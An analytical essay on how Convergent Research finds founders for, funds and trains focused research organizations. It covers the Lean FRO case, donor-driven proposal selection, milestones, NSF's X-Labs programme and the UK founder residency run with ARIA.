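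De Moura (2025) recalls in *The Making of Lean* that Microsoft's research leaders were still excited about Lean in early 2022 and gave him three new posts, including one for Ullrich. That August, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to Microsoft's leadership, and within months the company had shifted its attention to AI. There was also an economic downturn, and Microsoft cancelled Ullrich's post. In early 2023, the two men were writing a proposal for a focused research organization (FRO) without knowing whether it would succeed. De Moura left Microsoft in March and joined Amazon Web Services a few weeks later. They launched the FRO that summer with enough money for five years, including $5 million from Simons Foundation International.

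De Moura does not explain the delay, but the timing suggests that Microsoft's withdrawal mattered at least as much as Convergent's invitation. Someone with a good research job and a supportive employer may have no reason to found an FRO, even if their project suits an FRO perfectly. Convergent may therefore have to wait until the right person is free.

Lean shows that Convergent can start with a weak spot in a field and then look for leaders. But those leaders had already spent years on the solution, and Convergent only had to persuade them to move it to a different institution. Convergent might one day have to do more, because it tells donors who can give $10 million or more that they may commit to an FRO in an area of their choice before the FRO exists. If no scientist in that area has a plan, Convergent will have the money but will still need a leader.

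### Three abilities in one job

Leading an FRO requires scientific judgement, management skill, and the ability to win users and allies. A founder may be very good at one of these and poor at another.

Scientific judgement means deciding what to build, choosing a technical route and recognizing when that route has failed. The founders' records are strongest in this area, since most of them had invented or developed something close to what their FRO builds. Planning an FRO also tests this ability before much money is at stake. Marblestone told Clearer Thinking that E11 Bio's team spent most of a year, and more time after launch, breaking its project into parts. They had to work out how many proteins they needed to label neurons, how to make the neurons produce them, and which microscopes and chemistry to use. Neither a plan nor a list of inventions can show whether founders will give up their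 own method when a rival's works better.

Marblestone and Gamick report that founders have the most trouble with management. Some struggle to make important decisions quickly, to release results before they seem perfect, or to manage a growing and changing staff. Graduate schools rarely teach these skills. Marblestone and Gamick now advise founders to have executive coaches and, early on, to hire operational and technical leads with industry experience.

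Several FROs have paired the scientist with an experienced operator. Penman, E11 Bio's chief operating officer, had been a partner at IndieBio, a life science accelerator, where she funded and advised more than 160 companies, according to E11 Bio's *Jun Axup Penman*. Karspeck, who directs both research and operations at [C]Worthy, had led research teams at two start-ups, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Alicia Karspeck*. Imprint, which studies the immune system's record of past infections to find hidden causes of chronic disease, was already running as an early-stage FRO when it advertised for an operator in *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*.

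This division of labour isn't universal. Both of Cultivarium's leaders are scientists, although they gained experience of a large, fast operation at the testing laboratory. At EvE Bio, the chief executive's job has apparently passed from one founder to another, since The Org's *William Busa* lists Busa in the post that Houskeeper now holds.

An FRO also fails if nobody adopts what it builds. Marblestone and Gamick say that winning users takes "an entrepreneurial bent" and extensive work on outside relationships. They compare founders to ARPA programme managers, who must show other organizations what is possible and persuade them to act on it. Partners can also save an FRO time. Forest Neurotech's early access to Butterfly Network's ultrasound chips spared it months of work. [C]Worthy relies on CarbonPlan, an established climate data nonprofit, to package and distribute its models. The UK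 call favoured people who "thrive in collaborative environments" but did not ask for a record of winning users.

De Moura's history shows that a person can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. Before Lean, he built Z3, a widely used automated reasoning program whose main paper has more than 12,000 citations, so his technical judgement was not in doubt. But his relations with Lean's users were poor. As mathematicians took up the language, they sent more requests than he could handle. He stopped answering one mathematician, Kim Morrison, to "recover my sanity", and complained that users were "entitled brats". Some users threatened to start a rival version. In 2018 he began work on Lean 4 in private, and he stayed away from the community's first two annual meetings, leaving Ullrich to report on progress.

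Other people supplied what de Moura lacked. Volunteers kept the old version working and built the mathematical library that made Lean famous. Tom Ball, de Moura's manager at Microsoft, protected the project. When Ball left that role in 2019, a younger colleague saved the project by proposing a competition goal for AI that the laboratory's director loved. De Moura made peace with the users in 2022 and hired two he had quarrelled with, including Morrison, who later joined the FRO. In an interview with Gigante (2026), *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, he named listening to users as the first reason for Lean's success.

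A panel that interviewed de Moura alone in 2018 might reasonably have rejected him for how he treated users. His case is a better argument for judging a whole team than Convergent's remark about its most successful founders, though it is only one case. It also suggests that some of these abilities can improve a good deal over a few years.

### Is talent an obstacle?

Marblestone and Gamick write of FROs that "attracting talent is not an obstacle for this kind of research". Before the first FROs launched, people worried that good scientists would not join because they would have to give up academic freedom and the prospect of tenure, or valuable shares in a company, to build infrastructure in an untested kind of organization. FRO founders and staff have included department chairs, leaders of large projects at other institutes and people who helped found major corporate research labs. Marblestone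 and Gamick add that Nobel laureates have asked them whether an FRO would be the best option for a project.

Even when an FRO offers competitive salaries, it has to work hard to compete with major technology companies to fill some senior, very highly paid jobs. This problem is probably far more common for an FRO that needs AI experts than for one that needs microbiologists.

An FRO closes after a few years, so leading one can mean giving up a secure career. Lean FRO has partly avoided this problem by sharing its leader, de Moura, with Amazon Web Services. He still works there and serves as the FRO's chief architect in his spare time. This arrangement doesn't fit Convergent's statement that full-time executives lead its FROs, although Ullrich works alongside him and the FRO had 19 people by December 2025. Greiff, Imprint's chief technology officer, likewise remains a professor at Oslo, according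 to Convergent Research's *Victor Greiff*.

Others take that risk. Convergent expects people who leave a successful FRO to be among the world's experts in the new field it opened. But Marblestone conceded in 2023 that scientists in a subject with no prospect of a new industry, such as an obscure area of geology, might have difficulty finding their next job. The supply of willing people may therefore vary a good deal by field.

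Marblestone and Gamick's evidence consists of impressive examples. They don't report how many candidates refused an offer or how long jobs stayed vacant, and they have an interest in telling donors that good people are available. Demand for staff has also been small so far, since a dozen FROs with 10 to 30 employees each need only 120 to 360 people. Convergent would need about eight times as many people to fill 100 gaps, which is the lower estimate.

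Their claim is most convincing for staff, because an FRO that could not hire would soon be in visible trouble. A shortage of founders would be much harder to see. Convergent develops an idea only when it has a team to lead it, so a lack of willing leaders would not show up as unfilled posts at FROs.

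## From a short proposal to a funded plan

Willing founders still need a detailed plan and funding. In its usual US process, Convergent gives founders substantial help with the plan only after a donor has shown some interest in the idea.

### The route to a full proposal

Convergent Research promises not to share a proposal outside the organization without permission, but asks scientists to leave out confidential inventions that they haven't yet filed a patent for. It warns that creating an FRO is "often a stochastic process", meaning that chance plays a large part.

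Staff first skim the few-page proposal to judge whether the idea might suit an FRO. They then call specialists and talk repeatedly with the proposers, which may save an idea that starts out in the wrong form. For example, a lab head who asks for money to collect one dataset may have a method that would let fifty other labs collect their own.

Staff then check whether a donor in Convergent's network might fund the project. Convergent requires "sufficient funder interest" before it goes further, but doesn't define the term. It can't mean a signed commitment, because Convergent has found only a potential funder when the team starts its full proposal. A team can therefore write a full proposal and still get no money, a risk de Moura and Ullrich took when they wrote theirs for Lean.

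If there is enough interest, Convergent begins incubation, guiding the team as it writes a long technical proposal. E11 Bio's team spent most of a year on planning, and founders need an income during that time. A donor can give $1 million or more so that a team can do preliminary research full time while it writes. Founders without this funding presumably have to write the proposal while working their existing jobs.

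Outside experts review the full proposal and usually help to improve it. In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists in December 2025, Marblestone said that Convergent had extensively peer reviewed all of its FROs. But he said that a committee should not design an FRO, and that reviewers' comments are useful only if the reviewers understand projects this ambitious. He suggested that government agencies might give one programme manager the power to back unusual ideas and people. At Convergent the donor has much of that power, so a project could presumably go ahead even if several reviewers doubted it.

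### What the proposal must contain

Marblestone advises founders to begin with what they will build, then explain why it would be far better than anything available and how enough people would come to use it to change the field. He warns against merely proposing to investigate a question, work on a general area or form a strong collaboration. A proposal to "study the proteins in single cells" would be too vague, but reviewers could check whether a team had a credible plan to "measure them at a hundredth of today's cost".

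A full proposal must also cover the budget. Marblestone and Gamick say Convergent pushes teams to work out how much they really need and "just how lean they can be". A small budget is easier to raise but leaves less to spend if the first technical approach fails.

The section on users has to show how researchers would use the product. Marblestone and Gamick compare this to product development, because a successful demonstration isn't enough to get a tool into other labs. Suppose a team invents a cheap way to label brain tissue, but it requires a very expensive microscope. Most labs couldn't use it, so the team might also have to plan a central imaging service. After launch, each FRO recruits an "impact committee" of experts, separate from its scientific advisers, to give advice and make introductions that help the product spread.

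Finally, the team has to plan for the end of the money. Marblestone and Gamick say that the choice between a foundation, a state body and a company should depend on which could get the technology to the most users. That choice affects the work from the beginning:

- **Foundation.** Lean spreads as free software among mathematicians. Its users need someone to maintain it, but none of them would have to buy it.
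- **State body.** A large public project to map brains might adopt an FRO's mapping technology. The technology would then have to be cheap and reliable enough for that project's budget.
- **Company.** A business might sell the product or charge for a service. The FRO would have to settle the licensing terms so that academics and nonprofits kept free use for research.

Rodriques told FAS he would like governments to set up some FROs deliberately as a step towards larger programmes. For instance, an FRO could make a measurement cheap, and an agency could then pay to collect the data on a large scale. In any such plan, though, the future owner has usually promised nothing, so a team may spend five years preparing a tool for a public programme that the government then cancels.

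### Milestones

Convergent at first borrowed fixed numerical targets from DARPA. These appeal to donors because anyone can check whether a team has reached them. But Marblestone and Gamick found that teams learned most from their own failures, and a team that kept to its original targets would sometimes have to ignore what it had learned.

Convergent now advises teams to set several kinds of goals, which change at different speeds. The table shows how these could fit together for Parallel Squared, which is trying to make protein analysis much cheaper. Rodriques gives "100x cheaper proteomics" as an example of a well-defined product for an FRO. The intermediate goal and the go/no-go test in the table are illustrations, not Parallel Squared's own.

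| Kind of goal | When it changes | Example for Parallel Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim, or "North Star" | Rarely, if ever | Make protein analysis 100 times cheaper |
| Intermediate goal | When the team finds a better route | Analyse ten samples in one run as accurately as one |
| Go/no-go point | Ideally never, once the team has set the test | Stop if the team cannot separate the signals of combined samples |
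| Short-term task | Several times a year | Rerun a particular set of samples |

By autumn 2025, Parallel Squared had described methods for running nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. That December, Marblestone told FAS that FROs had improved the cost-performance of proteomics by 27 times. The two figures probably refer to the same advance, since running 27 samples together splits the cost of using an expensive machine among them. After a 27-fold reduction in cost, the institute would still need to make the analysis almost four times cheaper to reach a hundredfold reduction.

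But that calculation holds only if the machine accounts for the whole cost. Suppose instead that a $100 analysis consists of $90 for machine time and $10 for preparing the sample. Running 27 samples together cuts the machine cost to $3.33 per sample, but the total is still $13.33, only 7.5 times cheaper. Even an unlimited number of samples per run couldn't bring the total below $10 per sample.

These prices are invented, but they show how a fixed target can mislead a team. A DARPA-style contract for 100 samples per run would keep the team working on the machine after preparation had become the main expense. A team aiming for a hundredfold saving overall would turn to preparation instead and set new intermediate goals for it. It would also have a natural go/no-go point. If nobody could prepare a sample for less than $1, the team could not achieve the hundredfold saving, and it and its donors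 would have to decide whether a tenfold saving was worth the remaining money.

A team that can rewrite its goals several times a year can always appear to be on course. Go/no-go points help only if the team can't rewrite those too. Convergent is supposed to enforce the most critical milestones, but it isn't a neutral judge, because it also helps teams argue for changes of direction and wants donors to think well of its FROs. A cautious donor could agree on a test for stopping the project before work begins and ask an outside specialist to decide whether the team has passed.

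Explaining flexible goals to donors also takes effort. Donors may have different priorities, and an FRO that builds both software and laboratory equipment has two sets of goals to report.

### Gifts and donors

Because Convergent doesn't fund FROs itself, it has to find donors for each one. It asks for gifts at three levels:

- **$10 million or more** can anchor a new FRO. The donor may choose from a catalogue of ideas that Convergent has already reviewed, or promise to fund a future FRO in a chosen area.
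- **$1 million or more** can add to the funding of an FRO that has an anchor donor, or pay for a founding team's preliminary research.
- **$10,000 or more** can support roadmapping and the search for new projects.

A $10 million gift would cover half the cost of a $20 million FRO but only a fifth of a $50 million one. If an FRO needed $30 million and its anchor donor gave the $10 million minimum, Convergent would still have to raise $20 million, or twenty gifts of $1 million. A large anchor gift therefore saves a lot of fundraising, and its donor probably has more influence than anyone else over whether the project happens.

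In 2025, Convergent Research reported on the Gap Map's website more than $300 million in funding for ten projects. Its more recent figure is almost $400 million. Convergent Research thanks 47 funders, one of them anonymous. They include wealthy individuals such as Eric and Wendy Schmidt and the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, and foundations such as Sloan, Hewlett, Wellcome and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Companies, including Stripe and Amazon Web Services, and a few public bodies are also funders. Some funders are mainly concerned with AI.

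Convergent doesn't match these names to particular FROs, so outsiders can identify few of the anchors. ARIA, which isn't among the 47, funded the two British FROs. Simons Foundation International gave $5 million to Lean FRO, a large gift but below the usual anchor level. The Schmidts' philanthropic organization announced Convergent's creation, so they probably helped pay for the earliest FROs. At least seven of the funders work mainly on the climate or the ocean, and my guess, based only on those interests, is that they supported [C]Worthy. Without a fuller list, nobody outside Convergent can tell how much of its portfolio depends on two or three people.

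### Running short midway

Marblestone and Gamick say that raising money is hard for any research project, and harder when a fast-moving FRO needs more midway. They don't explain why, but several reasons seem likely. A struggling start-up could sell shares to investors who might expect to profit from its recovery, but an FRO has no shares to sell and often no revenue. It may also need the money because something has gone wrong, which is when a new donor has most reason to hesitate.

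Slow funding decisions are also expensive. An FRO with a five-year, $30 million budget spends an average of $500,000 a month. If a foundation takes six months to decide whether to fund it, the FRO needs another $3 million to keep its staff until then, and engineers who expect to lose their jobs may leave before the decision.

Convergent tries to raise as much of the budget as possible at the start, preferably from several donors who share the project's aims. It also builds long-term relationships with donors who might support any of its FROs. Rodriques similarly thinks it is a mistake for founders to "put their heads down" and concentrate on research once they have been funded, and says they should talk to funders regularly even when they don't need money. FROs can raise more money later, at least for new work. Cultivarium, for example, raised $10 million to build tools for researchers who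 study fungi.

Convergent also tells donors at the $1 million level that they can make a gift contingent on adequate progress. This protects the donor, but the FRO may lose the money just when a failed experiment has forced it to change its approach. Contingent gifts work best when the donor and the FRO agree in advance on what would count as failure.

Marblestone and Gamick would like to start some projects with only enough money to tackle the first few technical challenges and find out whether a full FRO is practical. At $1.5 million each, twenty such trials would cost $30 million, about as much as one FRO. Donors could then choose among ideas with some experimental evidence, and a failure would waste far less money. Founders without a wealthy supporter would also have a better chance of getting funded.

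Small first grants have drawbacks. A scientist may be less willing to leave a secure job for one year of funding than for five. A team that succeeds may also run out of money while its donors decide whether to fund the next stage, so the first grant would need to end with a quick decision or include enough money to cover the wait.

### Public money

Rodriques and Marblestone originally wanted the federal government to create FROs. Correa (2026), in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, recalls that federal agencies weren't ready to try the model until philanthropists had answered some basic questions about it. Correa runs the Federation of American Scientists and championed the original idea, so he is well informed but not neutral. Some federal money reached Convergent anyway, whose funders include the energy research agency ARPA-E and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric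 Administration.

Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, designed a larger scheme called X-Labs. An early version, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, proposed that the White House launch 20 independent labs by 2026. Each would receive $10 million to $50 million a year from the existing budgets of three science agencies. In August 2025, Watney proposed 25 labs, each funded at the same annual rate for seven years, according to the American Institute of Physics. That would cost $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion in total.

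The Institute for Progress's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* divides the awards into four types. X01 awards would support basic science institutions, and X02 awards would support focused nonprofits that build tools, much like FROs. X03 recipients would find, launch and oversee projects, so Marblestone and Gamick compare them to Convergent.

The White House has encouraged the idea twice. Its 2025 AI Action Plan recommended long-term agreements with FROs to speed up AI innovation and support science that uses AI. In July 2026, its *Science A New Golden Age* urged federal agencies to fund more kinds of organization, including "a new generation of mission-driven research organizations". These are recommendations, so an agency still has to find the money.

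The National Science Foundation (NSF) has done so through X-Labs, which it called Tech Labs when it asked for public comments in December 2025. It relaunched the programme under the new name in May 2026, with $1.5 billion over the next decade. Correa puts this at about 2% of NSF's research budget. NSF opened the first two topics, scientific instruments and quantum systems, in May. In September it announced three more, on biological sequences, the physical limits of computing and AI for physical systems.

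On 7 December 2026 NSF said it intended to select seven teams working on scientific instruments, the programme's first selections. One is Convergent's Theia Labs, which wants to map proteins and sugars inside tissue, molecule by molecule.

Teams go through several stages, which NSF set out in its call for proposals:

1. A team submits a written proposal of up to eight pages. NSF gives roughly equal weight to the team and to its mission.
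2. NSF invites the best teams to give an oral presentation, with a budget and milestones for a preparatory phase.
3. The selected teams receive up to $1.5 million each for Phase 0, which lasts 9 to 12 months. They write plans for governance, intellectual property and milestones, along with small, medium and large budgets for the next phase.
4. NSF chooses which teams continue to Phase 1, which lasts two to three years and pays up to $50 million a year.
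5. Successful teams may win further support in Phase 2.

Phase 0 is very close to the small first grant that Marblestone and Gamick want. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz (*A New Model for Science Funding*, 2026) that teams should use Phase 0 to make some technical progress and take NSF "from disbelief to doubt". He also wants to bet on teams instead of projects. According to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*, Phase 0 was to start in December and last nine months, so NSF should choose teams for Phase 1 around autumn 2027.

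NSF will probably have to be very selective. Spread evenly over ten years, $1.5 billion is $150 million a year, enough for only three labs at the maximum rate. NSF could support more labs by giving smaller awards, but it also has four other topics to fund.

NSF's milestones are stricter than those Convergent now recommends. In Phase 1, most of the money depends on "progress milestones" with measurable results, and NSF pays after it accepts the work. Smaller payments for regular reports help cover basic operations. A team can ask to renegotiate its milestones, and NSF doesn't expect even good teams to reach all of them. But a team that unexpectedly needs a year to change its method might struggle to pay its staff unless it has other donors.

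The independence rules are particularly difficult for Convergent because its other FROs are subsidiaries and it sits on their boards. By Phase 1, a lab must be able to hire, spend and change its technical approach without a parent institution's approval. It must also own its inventions, and it cannot share a board with its parent. NSF lets an existing organization host a team during Phase 0, so Theia Labs can begin under Convergent, but it will probably need a more independent structure to continue. Rodriques had hoped the programme would include an award for organizations that create labs, but it does not.

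X-Labs also has a more commercial purpose than most FROs. NSF wants its teams to go beyond publications and datasets and produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". Rodriques had urged NSF to support work that was far from the market or intended as a free public good, because the private sector was least likely to pay for it. A team inventing a new microscope could probably satisfy NSF, but one that wanted only to build a free dataset would have more trouble.

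Correa acknowledges several objections to the programme. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent labs. Some academics fear that X-Labs will take money from university research, and other critics worry that independent labs will be hard to hold to account. Correa replies that the money comes from NSF's technology directorate, not from the directorates that fund ordinary research grants. That answers the concern about ordinary grants, though the technology directorate could have spent the same money on universities in other ways. On accountability, he thinks NSF should tell the public what it funded and what each lab produced, but shouldn't have to approve every decision a lab makes.

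### Donors as a filter

A scientist with an excellent idea may write a poor short proposal, and at Convergent the work that would make the idea convincing starts only after the search for an interested donor. The unglamorous tools that Convergent values are probably the hardest to sell to a donor from a brief description.

The best argument for this order is that it saves founders' time. A full proposal can take most of a year, and it would be unkind to ask for one that nobody was likely to fund. Early interest from a donor also gives scientists a reason to do the planning, which they otherwise tend to neglect. Convergent has dozens of donors with different tastes, so an idea that doesn't interest one may appeal to another. Its FROs in mathematics, astronomy and ocean carbon show that donors will support subjects well outside medicine.

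But those FROs came from ideas that passed. Convergent doesn't publish how many technically promising proposals stopped for lack of a donor, or what they were about, so outsiders can't measure the loss. The catalogue of reviewed ideas helps a little, because a donor may pick up a neglected project later, though its founder may have taken another job by then.

Rodriques called the matching of projects with philanthropists "somewhat ad hoc" and argued that open federal calls would be more predictable. When money has already been set aside for a call, applicants know the deadline and the rules and can judge whether a proposal is worth writing. However, a philanthropist can often move faster and can back an idea that a panel would find too strange.

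Convergent could keep its donors and still weaken the filter by asking some of them to contribute to a common fund for first-stage work. With $15 million, it could give $1.5 million each to ten teams chosen on technical merit, then look for anchor donors once the teams had results. Donors would have to give up some control over the subjects funded, which may be why Convergent has found this kind of money hard to raise.

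Public calls also limit which ideas can be funded, but applicants can see the limits. NSF chooses topics in which it considers American competitiveness a priority, and a scientist with a good idea in another area has to wait for a topic that fits. Neither Lean FRO nor [C]Worthy would have clearly fit any of the first five topics.

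## The six-month founder residency in the UK

In Britain, Convergent ran a public competition for funding from ARIA and trained five teams for six months before they pitched for the money. It has published more about this founder residency than about how it chose any of its American founders.

### ARIA's part in the scheme

Parliament created ARIA to back research that is too speculative for most other funders. It follows the American ARPA model and began with £800 million, according to Lab News' *What should the new Advanced Research & Invention Agency look like?* Each programme director has about £50 million for a set of projects, according to Venture Café Edinburgh's *High Risk, High Reward* (2026). The directors work within broad areas that ARIA calls opportunity spaces, such as scalable neural interfaces, programmable plants and mathematics for safe AI.

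In May 2024 ARIA invited outside organizations to propose new ways of getting practical results from those areas, and almost 200 applied. ARIA introduced the nine it had picked on 9 October, in *Meet our Activation Partners* (2024), and gave Convergent the aim of developing "an initial cohort of 1-2 FROs". Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) is now dated 9 October 2025, but in it Convergent promises to open a call in spring 2025, so the date is almost certainly a year late.

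Convergent described the partnership as more or less its first chance to look for gaps in a funding agency's own areas and help "create a performer" to fill them. A performer, in ARPA's vocabulary, is a group that carries out funded work. A programme director who needs twenty engineers to build one instrument has nobody to fund if no such team exists. Convergent told applicants that they should propose projects that ARIA's ordinary programme funding would not make possible. A project could be outside the current programmes, or inside one but in need of a new organization.

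### Choosing five teams

Selection ran from early 2025 to late May, in the steps that Convergent Research set out in its call:

1. Teams could send a concept paper, a very short form about the project. Convergent strongly recommended this optional step, because its staff would comment before the team wrote anything longer.
2. Teams wrote a five-page proposal on their technical approach, the results they expected and their plan, with an argument for why the work needed an FRO.
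3. In April, selected applicants spent about an hour on a video call with a panel of experts, who judged both the technical merit of the idea and the applicants' potential as leaders.
4. On 15 May, the finalists spent a day in person with ARIA and Convergent.
5. In late May, Convergent invited the successful teams to join the residency.

The finalist day took place in London. According to the timetable in Convergent Research's *Call for UK FRO Proposals*, teams worked on part of their plans in the morning and discussed their long-term ambitions and main assumptions with ARIA and Convergent. In the afternoon, while the teams prepared a five-minute pitch, Convergent interviewed them about their strategy and who was on the team. The timetable allowed an hour for the pitches, so there can't have been more than twelve finalist teams.

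A day like this shows how people explain a plan and respond to criticism, but it shows much less about how they would manage a growing staff. The residency let ARIA and Convergent watch five teams at work for six months before ARIA gave any of them millions of pounds.

ARIA's programme directors also helped to evaluate the applicants. Mary Wang, Convergent's head of strategic initiatives, says their involvement supplied the "institutional gravity" needed to convince leading scientists that Britain was the best place to build an FRO (Shah, 2026, *One year of Activation Partners*). Wang was praising a funder in that funder's own publication, but scientists plausibly take a call for applications more seriously when the people who control the funding are involved.

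Shah, who manages the partnerships at ARIA, writes that the number of proposals far exceeded expectations. Two of ARIA's other partners attracted more, with over 600 people applying for fellowships that place AI researchers in science laboratories and close to 400 applications for help with testing risky ideas in neurotechnology. But nearly 100 is still a large number for the FRO residency, because applicants had to plan an entire organization and agree to lead it full time. The number shows a lot of interest in the model but is weaker evidence of how many of the plans were good, since Convergent has not said whether the sixth-best team was almost as strong as the fifth or much weaker.

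### Training alongside a job

The residency began in mid-June 2025 with a week together in the UK and ended in December. Convergent asked for about 20 hours a week, with four or five for online sessions and ten to fifteen for the team's own technical and operational plan. Each participant could receive £20,000, and Convergent covered travel for up to two members of each team.

The residency involved about 520 hours of work over 26 weeks, paid at roughly £38 an hour. Convergent designed it so that people could keep their jobs, although some needed their employer's approval. Anyone who kept a full-time job would have worked close to 60 hours a week, which probably deterred some able people with young families or demanding employers.

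Experienced founders mentored the teams, and specialists taught them about operations, law and finance. Each team also had to organize a roadmapping workshop on its own field. Convergent's staff usually hold these workshops to find a problem worth solving. The residents already had one, so they could use the workshop to check whether other specialists in their field agreed with their diagnosis and to learn what they had overlooked.

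They also interviewed potential users. An ecology team might plan to update its forecast every day, for example, and then learn from the interviews that land managers make decisions once a season. It is much cheaper to discover this before hiring anyone.

Teams also chose a legal form during the six months. Convergent expected most to become nonprofits, either independent or subsidiaries of another nonprofit, but it was willing to consider a limited company.

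The residency ended with a pitch day at the National Theatre in London, and 90 people had signed up for it, according to Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium*. Convergent had planned the pitch day for early 2026 but held it in December.

The payments to residents were a small part of the cost of creating an FRO. If each team had two or three members, the five teams together received £200,000 to £300,000, or 1% to 1.4% of the £21 million that ARIA then awarded. Staff and events were extra. In 2026, Convergent Research's *Partner, UK Partnerships & Programmes* offered £150,000 to £200,000 a year for someone to run the residency and Convergent's other British work, about as much as eight to ten residents received.

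### Why Convergent trained founders as a group

Convergent had previously coached founders one team at a time. In ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation*, published about halfway through the residency, Marblestone gave several reasons for moving from this "ad-hoc founder development" to a cohort. Convergent could prepare better teaching materials if several teams used them at once. Founders could learn skills from each other. A final event would bring funders and early users together while the teams could still improve their proposals.

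Marblestone hoped that the residents would develop "muscle memory" for five things:

- acting quickly
- experimenting rigorously
- working to milestones
- involving early users
- deciding how the product would have its effect after the FRO ended

He said that Convergent's most successful teams had all shared these abilities. He didn't say whether its less successful teams had lacked them, so it is hard to know which of the five matter.

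Some of them are also easier to teach in a part-time course. Before it has any staff, a team can interview users, write milestones and plan for the end of its funding, but it can't find out what happens when twenty employees miss a milestone. Two or three people writing a plan get little practice at the management tasks that founders find hardest. Marblestone and Gamick present the cohort as one way to spread management skills from one FRO to another, along with mentoring from board members and peers after launch. That seems right, because the residency can prepare people to start an FRO, but they will have to learn much of the management on the job.

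### The five projects

ARIA described the residents as former start-up founders, leaders of research institutes and independent research organizations, university faculty, and other scientists from academia and industry. The table compares ARIA's September descriptions of their projects with the subjects Convergent listed for the pitch day.

| Project in September 2025 | Subject at the December pitch day | Result |
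|---|---|---|
| High-throughput tools for understanding brain connections in disease | Mapping brain connections as they change | Became Meridial, with £14 million from ARIA |
| Measurements on the ground combined with Earth observation, to monitor and forecast ecosystems | Ecological forecasting | Became Echo Labs, with £7 million from ARIA |
| AI software that makes global environmental data easier to use | "Frictionless systems for environmental intelligence" | Not launched under the scheme |
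| Heat-resistant algae to save coral reefs | "Climate-proofing corals" | Not launched under the scheme |
| Hardware for governing AI systems in ways that others can verify | "Hardware for trustworthy AI" | Not launched under the scheme |

The brain project seems to have changed most. In September its emphasis was on studying many samples quickly to understand disease, but by December it had shifted to following connections over time. Workshops and user interviews should produce this kind of revision, though a one-line summary may change for many reasons.

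Mehmet Fisek is the founder and chief executive of Meridial. Neuroscientists who want to see individual connections between neurons mostly study tissue removed from the brain, so they must infer change from still images. Meridial is building a microscope platform to follow these connections in a living animal over long periods, both within one brain region and between distant ones. Researchers could then test a drug by comparing an animal's connections before and after treatment.

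Kaja Wasik, Tosca Tindall and Molly Blank founded Echo Labs in London, with Wasik as chief executive. They compare their aim to weather forecasting. According to ARIA, they want to overcome three obstacles: collecting ecological data is slow and expensive, existing datasets are incompatible, and current models do not capture how ecosystems change. Echo Labs plans to combine large-scale measurement with machine learning in a continuously updated model, which would estimate how resilient an ecosystem is and give early warning of damage.

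Echo Labs has a less obvious end point than Meridial, which can show that its microscope follows a given set of connections for a given time. Echo Labs' live model of the world's ecosystems is useful only while somebody keeps supplying it with data, so Echo Labs needs to find a long-term owner for the model, perhaps a public agency, well before its own funding ends.

It also has half as much money as Meridial, and less than Convergent had told applicants to plan for. If an employee costs £120,000 a year including overheads (my assumption), £7 million would employ about 12 people for five years, with nothing left for equipment. That headcount is near the bottom of Convergent's usual range. But Convergent Research (2026) called both awards "initial", so more may follow. Convergent Research's *Echo Labs* names only ARIA as a supporter.

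ARIA and Convergent announced the two launches without explaining why they had passed over the other three projects or what those teams would do next. In autumn 2025, Marblestone and Gamick listed two of the subjects, the control of AI systems and the protection of coral reefs, among the problems for which Convergent was investigating possible FROs. The third project, on environmental data, may have overlapped too much with Echo Labs, but that is a guess. Each of the three teams still left with a detailed plan that it could take to another funder or turn into a company.

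### Why two out of five is not a success rate

If about 100 groups applied, 5% entered the residency and 2% received funding for an FRO. Two of the five teams that entered, or 40%, received funding.

The 40% doesn't measure how well the training worked, because as long as ARIA kept to its plan for one or two FROs, no more than two could come out of the cohort, however good the teams were. With the same two winners, the rate would have been 20% if Convergent had admitted ten teams and trained them equally well, and 100% if it had admitted only those two.

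The size of the awards also mattered. The same £21 million would have funded three FROs, each with as much money as Echo Labs.

Fifty Years, an investment firm that is another of ARIA's partners, trains scientists to start companies. In its first 15 months in Britain, it supported 86 scientists and engineers, who created 26 companies and raised over £7.5 million. That is only about £290,000 per company, but the founders could approach any investor who liked their idea instead of competing for one or two places.

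ARIA could have funded one team or none, but it funded two, the most it had planned for. Presumably its staff thought that at least two of the proposals were good enough. But those teams had already come through a competition with nearly 100 entrants, and they might have written equally good plans without the training. To separate the effect of the training from that of selection, Convergent could ask outside experts to compare each team's five-page application with its final proposal, without telling them which teams had won funding. It could also follow some of the groups that narrowly missed a place in the residency.

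### When the money comes first

The British scheme had a funder, broad subjects and a likely award size before it had applicants, the reverse of the usual American order.

| | Usual US route | UK residency |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any field in which a donor is interested | ARIA's opportunity spaces |
| Funding | Convergent seeks a donor for each idea | ARIA planned one or two awards before the call |
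| Income while planning | Only if a donor provides it | £20,000 per participant |
| Time to write the full plan | Varies; most of a year for E11 Bio | Six months, part time |
| Limit on launches | The number of willing donors | One or two in the round |
| Training | One team at a time | Five teams together |

Marblestone thinks scientists usually lack a reason to plan, and putting the money first gives them one. The British applicants knew that at least one of them would probably get an award, and they didn't need a wealthy supporter to pay them while they wrote the full proposal.

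The process was also quick. Convergent explained the call in a webinar on 31 January 2025 and launched both FROs less than 15 months later, on 21 April 2026. ARIA had made its choice by mid-February 2026, within three months of the pitch day. By comparison, Lean FRO launched almost two years after Convergent first approached de Moura, probably in large part because he still had a good job at Microsoft.

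But a fixed timetable might have missed de Moura, because a residency that starts in June suits people who happen to be free then. It also limits how much planning residents can do. The 520 hours equal 13 full-time weeks, far less than E11 Bio's team needed.

ARIA's choice of subjects excluded other people. Convergent's astrophysics project, Dragonfly, would probably have had no chance in this call, however good its plan.

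The limit on awards can cause two kinds of mistakes. In a strong year, the third-best team goes unfunded even if it is better than most existing FROs. In a weak year, a funder that has publicly promised a new organization may feel it has to choose a team, whereas an American donor who dislikes a proposal can keep the money.

Training people together also has a drawback when they are competing for the same awards, because each team has some reason to keep its best ideas to itself. I doubt this did much harm here. The coral team would have lost little by helping the brain team interview its users, since their projects had almost nothing else in common. The harm would be greater if five teams had rival plans for the same tool.

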